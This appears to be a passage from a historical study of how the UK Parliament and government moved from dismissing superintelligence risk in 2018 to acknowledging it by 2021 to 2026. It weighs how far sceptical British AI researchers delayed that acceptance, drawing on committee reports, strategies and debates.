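In its summary, the committee took a position on superintelligence that any of the critics might have taken. The peers wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed machines far more intelligent than people, but they believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

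The summary has no footnote for this judgement, and the report has no chapter or section on superintelligence. The closest support is in two passages near the beginning, and their footnotes name the witnesses whose evidence the committee used.

| What the committee wrote | Evidence cited |
|---|---|
| There has been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence | Michael Wooldridge |
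| Many AI researchers and others think the public has an unduly negative view of AI | Toby Walsh; Will Slocombe; Ocado; the Foundation for Responsible Robotics |
| Talk of superintelligence distracts attention from more immediate risks | John Naughton; Toby Walsh |

In a passage on the categories of AI, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence distinguished general from narrow AI and said it would use "artificial intelligence" to mean the narrow kind unless it stated otherwise. It explained that narrow systems had made great progress and would probably have the greatest effect on people's lives, while general AI had hardly progressed. This definition kept superintelligence out of most of the report before the peers had weighed the arguments about it.

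Wooldridge's written evidence is the only source for the claim about progress. He was well qualified to make that claim, and most of his colleagues would have agreed with it in early 2018. But a lack of progress up to 2018 did not show how quickly progress might come later, and Bostrom's argument did not depend on recent progress. OpenAI released the first of its GPT language models in June 2018, two months after the report came out.

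The other two statements come from a chapter on public understanding. Witnesses blamed Hollywood and inaccurate journalism for frightening people. Some shared the research councils' 2010 fear of a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times told the committee that an article with robots or AI in its headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks.

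The committee attributed the distraction argument, which Winfield had made in 2014, to its witnesses. Naughton was a professor at the Open University who wrote about technology for the Observer. Walsh was an AI researcher in Sydney and a well-known sceptic about the singularity, although he also campaigned with Sharkey against autonomous weapons. Nothing the committee quoted from either man included the kind of measurement that Hoes and Gilardi later attempted.

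The peers accepted only part of the complaint. They concluded that coverage of AI was extensive and important but could "occasionally" be sensationalist. They advised the government against trying to promote an entirely positive view of AI, and wanted it to explain the risks as well as build trust. They also reported a complaint that researchers themselves had exaggerated what AI could do. Kathleen Richardson, a professor who studies robot ethics, and her co-author Nika Mahnič accused scientists of inflating AI's potential in order to win grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter asked why AI researchers were not working with journalists to get better stories published.

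### How much influence do the footnotes show?

None of these footnotes names Boden, Bryson, Shadbolt, Winfield or Sharkey. One cites Sharkey's foundation, but it concerns the public's view of AI in general. The committee reached a conclusion that the critics shared, but where it cited sources for its reasons, they were mainly other people.

This could mean that the critics made little difference, because the committee would have heard the same opinion from Wooldridge and Walsh without them. Or the critics' articles and lectures since 2014 may have helped make that opinion respectable. Naughton's newspaper, for instance, had published both Winfield and Bryson on the subject, though he could have reached his view without them. Footnotes would not show this kind of influence, because they record which documents a committee used, not what its members had read or heard earlier.

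It is similarly hard to tell from the oral evidence how much the critics influenced the peers. Winfield, Sharkey and Bostrom each had perhaps an hour with the committee, and its conclusions were much closer to the critics' view than to Bostrom's. The peers may have found the critics more convincing, or they may have decided before hearing any witnesses that a committee with nine months to report should concentrate on data, jobs and the health service.

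The report also drew on the risk researchers' work, mostly on subjects other than superintelligence. It opens with a story about an ordinary day in a world full of AI, in which the reader receives a fraudulent email that imitates a partner's writing style. The footnote cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 study by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI and others. The peers also recommended that researchers consider how their work might be misused. They were evidently willing to listen to these institutes about crimes that AI might soon make easier.

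The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also relied on Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously run MIRI, for part of its history of AI. He had argued that later writers exaggerated how much early researchers had promised. The peers used his work to question the usual story of the first "AI winter", writing that it was unclear whether James Lighthill's critical report of 1973 had led to cuts in research funding. They still concluded that AI had gone through repeated cycles of excitement and disappointment, and that "a note of caution" would be wise. That history probably made them more sceptical of predictions about superintelligence, as it did Bundy.

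### The government's replies

The government replied to the MPs in January 2017 but did not set up the standing commission they had asked for. It had also failed to create a leadership council for robotics, which ministers had agreed to in March 2015. When the MPs asked in 2016 why the council did not exist, the government answered that "things have moved on". In its first written evidence to the inquiry, the government had listed several bodies that were discussing the effects of AI on society, but did not include itself.

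The government was slow to deal even with robotics and digital skills, so its neglect of superintelligence is weak evidence that the critics influenced it.

Ministers took more interest in AI from 2017, mainly for economic reasons. A review by Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti recommended ways to make Britain the best place for AI businesses, and in November the government's industrial strategy named AI as one of four "Grand Challenges". The government then set up new bodies, including an Office for Artificial Intelligence, an AI Council drawn largely from industry and universities, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Centre took on some of the work the MPs had intended for their commission, but none of the new bodies was created to study superintelligence.

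The government replied to the Lords in June 2018, largely by pointing to these new bodies. It refused to change its definition of an autonomous weapon, so Sharkey's most specific success with the committee had no effect on policy. The peers had made no recommendation about superintelligence, so ministers did not need to state a position on it.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019, which could have brought back the subject of superintelligence. The leading AI countries would use the summit to agree on norms for how people build, use and regulate AI. The peers called fears about AI unrealistic in the same document, but they thought the mundane risks were reason enough for international rules. The government did not hold the summit by that date, and Britain hosted its first global AI summit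 in November 2023.

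## How much did the critics slow official acceptance of AI risk?

The Lords committee of 2018 agreed with the critics that the real risks of AI were mundane, but it might have reached that conclusion without hearing from them. The critics slowed official acceptance only if Parliament and government would have taken superintelligence seriously sooner without the objections of Boden, Winfield, Sharkey and the others. We can't observe what would have happened without them, but we can work out what the records should contain if they slowed acceptance and what they should contain if they didn't.

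Evidence that the critics made a difference would include officials citing them when setting superintelligence aside, and proposals to deal with it disappearing after the critics gave advice. Evidence that they made little difference would include British officials giving other reasons for their position, and a government that did not depend on the critics' advice reaching the same position at about the same time.

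### Did officials act on the critics' advice?

Officials rarely cited the critics on AI risk. In 2016, MPs used Boden's Cambridge lecture to describe the limits of existing AI, and in 2018, peers cited other people's doubts about superintelligence.

The clearest sign of a critic impressing a politician comes from Winfield's evidence to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October 2017. After Winfield compared AIs to washing machines, the chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, remarked that it was "almost like stripping away the mystique", and Winfield agreed. But a few minutes later another member, the sociologist Lord Giddens, raised Searle's Chinese room argument himself, and Winfield only supplied its name. Giddens argued that a machine could never know the meaning of things because it does not live in a society and a culture. At least one peer was therefore already sceptical for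 his own reasons.

The risk institutes' main proposal in those years was a commission like Mary Warnock's. MPs backed a version of it in 2016, but ministers never set it up. No published document connects that decision with a critic's advice. Ministers also refused Sharkey's request for a new definition of autonomous weapons, so they were not simply taking the critics' side.

The committee's sceptical verdict is weak evidence of influence because the peers would probably have reached it anyway. Take some made-up figures. If the critics mattered, the chance of such a verdict was 95%, and if they did not, it was still 80%. Someone who began with an open mind, at 50%, should then raise the probability that the critics mattered to

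0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

### What else could explain the neglect?

The first alternative explanation is that AI in 2016 to 2018 was visibly narrow. A minister could see without Boden's help that a program that won at Go did nothing else. If this was the main reason for slow acceptance, official interest should have risen once a single system could do many kinds of work.

Ministers also wanted economic growth. The University of Birmingham traces the National AI Strategy of 2021 to the 2017 review of how to grow the British AI industry. At the launch, the minister Chris Philp said the strategy laid "the foundations for the next ten years' growth", according to Global Government Forum's *UK makes bid to become global AI superpower*. A government that wants growth might accept that superintelligence is a risk and still avoid restricting the companies that could build it.

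More immediate problems also took up officials' attention. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns, broke in March 2018, a month before the Lords report. Committees were also hearing about automation and jobs, and Brexit occupied much of the government's time. The UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, published in early 2021 in reply to a follow-up Lords report, began with public understanding and data.

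The critics could have had an influence even if these explanations are right. Winfield's evidence may have persuaded the peers partly because it matched what they could see for themselves, and it may have suited ministers because he asked for standards that industry could accept.

### The United States in 2016

The American government reached much the same position without relying on the British critics. In October 2016, the month of the Commons report, President Obama's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council accepted what it took to be the consensus of experts in industry, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. But it asked officials to monitor progress towards important AI milestones, and it thought the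 best way to prepare for long-term risks was to deal with smaller, existing ones.

This is good evidence that Britain did not need Boden or Winfield to reach its position. Sceptical experts in general may still have made a difference, because America had its own, including Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, and the council gave expert opinion as a reason. The British critics were a small part of this larger group, and if all the sceptics in both countries had kept quiet, officials might have worried sooner.

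### The sentence in the 2021 strategy

In September 2021 the UK government acknowledged the risk in its *National AI Strategy*, where it said that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unpredictable changes this would bring. "Non-aligned" is the risk researchers' word for an AI whose goals conflict with what people want, so the strategy describes the danger in Bostrom's terms rather than the critics'.

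It is one sentence in a document of about 60 pages, and the next paragraph turns to risks "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. Two of the ten governance actions follow it up, one to coordinate work across government on assessing long-term risks and the other to work with defence officials and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. Neither had a budget or a deadline. The government also promised to consider general AI as "a top-level security issue".

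Even so, the strategy came out 14 months before ChatGPT, when most of the critics were still saying what they had said in 2015. That timing counts against the idea that they kept the subject out of government. It also slightly weakens the explanation that officials were slow to accept the risk because AI systems were visibly narrow, since few people outside the field had yet used a general one. Specialists had seen OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020 that could attempt many kinds of task, and risk researchers had been advising officials for years. The strategy does not explain which of these led to its sentence on AI risk.

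How long the delay was depends on what counts as acceptance.

| Form of acceptance | First clear British case | Time since the warning of May 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| A select committee quotes the warning | October 2016 | about 2½ years |
| A government strategy accepts the risk | September 2021 | about 7 years |
| A public body tests AI for the risk | November 2023 | about 9½ years |
| A law restricts the most powerful AI | none by October 2026 | more than 12 years |

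The critics could have caused at most part of the first three delays. They probably did not cause the fourth, because Winfield wanted stricter rules for AI than ministers did.

Britain also acted early by international standards. It held the first global summit on AI safety and opened one of the first government institutes for testing advanced models. If the critics had seriously slowed official acceptance, Britain should have lagged behind comparable countries. However, it also had Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centres and DeepMind, which might have led the government to act even sooner without the critics.

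### What changed in 2023?

By 2023 millions of people had used a general-purpose AI. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, dated a "huge shift in what AI means to people" to the release of ChatGPT.

Official policy changed over the following months. In a white paper that March, ministers still mentioned existential risk from AGI only as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk. In April they announced £100 million for a taskforce on the new models. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Six days later the three heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Sunak announced the summit in June.

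The countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed that substantial risks might come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The House of Lords Library quotes this in a briefing on loss of control, and says the government launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

In a paper on future risks that October, the UK government wrote that debate about AGI had intensified as the leading models became more general. It added that a model could be dangerous without being AGI, because the risk depends on what the model can do and how people use it. Officials could therefore act without first deciding whether Boden was right about human-level AI.

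Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI in 2023, later attributed the change to advances in technology. He told the Lords in January 2026 that AGI had been "more a theoretical thought experiment than a serious possibility" when he took his first AI course in 1999, and that the technology had since moved faster than anyone expected (Parallel Parliament, 2026, a website that republishes the parliamentary record). "Anyone" is an exaggeration, but he did not say that officials had listened to the wrong experts.

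The critics failed to stop official acceptance of AI risk in 2023. Sharkey publicly dismissed the threat that May, and ministers still went ahead with the summit. This is weak evidence of how much weight his opinion carried in 2017, when it agreed with what most people could see.

### Parliament in 2026

In October 2025, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, listed AI that evades human control among possible future threats. He said that AI might never "mean" us harm but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. This is also the usual reply to Boden.

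Lord Fairfax took up McCallum's warning in the January debate in which Camrose spoke. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, was the main doubter. She said there was a lot of hype about AGI and that language models might never reach it without some kind of body. She preferred to talk about power cuts and undersea cables.

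Three weeks later Lord Hunt called for an international moratorium, in a debate also on Parallel Parliament (2026). The peers mostly argued about whether a moratorium could work, and none called the danger imaginary. Lord Strasburger thought a moratorium and binding rules were the only hope. Lord Tarassenko considered a moratorium unenforceable, and Lord Markham feared that it would leave the field to North Korea or al-Qaeda.

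Nobody in either debate named any of the British critics. Tarassenko cited Yann LeCun as an example of a sceptic and described his view as a minority one. He also supported Baroness Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, which the Alan Turing Institute could help to run. MPs had asked for a commission at the same institute ten years earlier.

Lord Clement-Jones had changed his emphasis most, so if Winfield persuaded him in 2017, the effect did not last. In 2018 his committee wanted to leave AI to the existing regulators of each sector. He now told the House that, under that approach, "you cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator", and he had signed an international call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on how to build it safely.

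These debates make Parliament as a whole look more worried than it is, because peers who care about a subject choose to speak on it. Fairfax, Hunt and Baroness Foster all thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, for its support. More than 100 parliamentarians back its campaign, out of more than 1,400 in the two Houses.

Ministers have been more careful. In an answer on 26 January, the government said people were still debating whether superintelligence was achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A week later Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that some experts expect AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, and promised to legislate "where necessary" but "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). The AI Security Institute had by then tested more than 30 models, though companies take part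 voluntarily. The government was putting about £500 million into a unit that supports British AI companies, and up to £15 million into a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Although the fund is only part of its spending on safety, the government was clearly still putting growth first.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also held a hearing on the subject in December 2025, which its chair, Lord Alton, opened by quoting Hawking's warning to the BBC. Sir Desmond Swayne MP asked the two witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to ten. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville answered "Eleven". Mollick gave it a four or five, but told the committee that his answer should not discourage it from listening to people who were more worried. In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier,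 a government update on AI had listed no bill on the most powerful models.

### Critics who worked with the risk institutes

Several of the critics had friendly working relations with the institutes whose warnings they rejected. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk invited Boden to lecture and described her as "uniquely well-placed" to discuss AI's near-term and long-term prospects. Bostrom's institute invited Lawrence to give a seminar after he harshly reviewed Bostrom's book. Winfield told the Lords committee that he was an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

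The critics still disagreed with the institutes. Boden used her lecture to argue the sceptics' case, and an associate fellowship does not commit anyone to a centre's opinions. But people who wanted to keep superintelligence out of public discussion would hardly have helped the main institutes in the field to discuss it. The peers who heard Winfield mention his fellowship also had little reason to think they had to choose between his advice and the institutes' advice.

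These connections may even have made acceptance easier. Critics and risk researchers both wanted engineers to test AI thoroughly and be able to explain its decisions. When the government set up an institute to test AI models in 2023, it could draw on an idea both groups had supported. It is hard to say how much that helped, since companies and security officials wanted testing too.

### Was the scepticism political?

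Some people express scepticism about a danger for reasons other than finding out the truth. Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, wrote a paper in 2018 about whether people might use doubts about superintelligence as a political tool. He introduced it in *October Newsletter*.

Baum's main model was the tobacco industry, which spent decades casting doubt on the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. He thought AI companies might do the same and would find plenty of respectable experts to quote. Many of the people who know most about AI also build it, so they may have a conflict of interest. Baum also described a milder kind of political scepticism, in which researchers play down alarming predictions to protect their field's reputation and funding. In 2018 he found only hints that either was happening.

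One of his hints came from Britain. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, had written for the European Parliament that year, advising legislators not to fear AI but to marvel at the skill of the people who create it. The research council's fear of a backlash in 2010 also fits the milder pattern, although that fear was not about superintelligence. Sharkey and Bishop do not fit it, because they publicly warned about existing AI.

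Nothing in the published British record resembles the tobacco industry's campaign. Baum had also foreseen that companies might express concern to appear responsible, and in 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies did warn of a risk of extinction from AI, whatever their reasons. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, describes talk of superintelligence as itself "very intentional political work", and gives the British taskforce as an example of a government body devoted to extreme, hypothetical risks.

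Baum warned that other people can use honest scepticism for their own ends. The nearest British case is in the 2021 strategy, where ministers quoted the 2018 Lords report to defend leaving AI to existing regulators. But the quoted sentence was about AI in general, and ministers acknowledged the risk from AGI in the same document, so their argument for relying on existing regulators did not depend on denying that risk.

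### How much of the delay did the critics cause?

The documents show that the critics advised both inquiries, directly or through their published work, and that the government accepted the risk in writing in 2021 and began spending money on it in 2023. No published document shows an official dropping a proposal about superintelligence on a critic's advice.

The visible limits of AI and the wish for growth probably explain most of the neglect between 2014 and 2018, since the American government took the same position. The critics may plausibly have made politicians more comfortable with that neglect by assuring them that serious scientists did not share Hawking's fears. If so, they may have delayed acceptance by some months, or perhaps a year or two, but that range is a guess. A much longer delay is unlikely, because the 2021 strategy came out while the critics were still making their case.

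Private papers could change this assessment if, for example, they included an early draft of the Lords report with a chapter on superintelligence that the committee removed after hearing Winfield. Government files from 2018 normally become public after 20 years.
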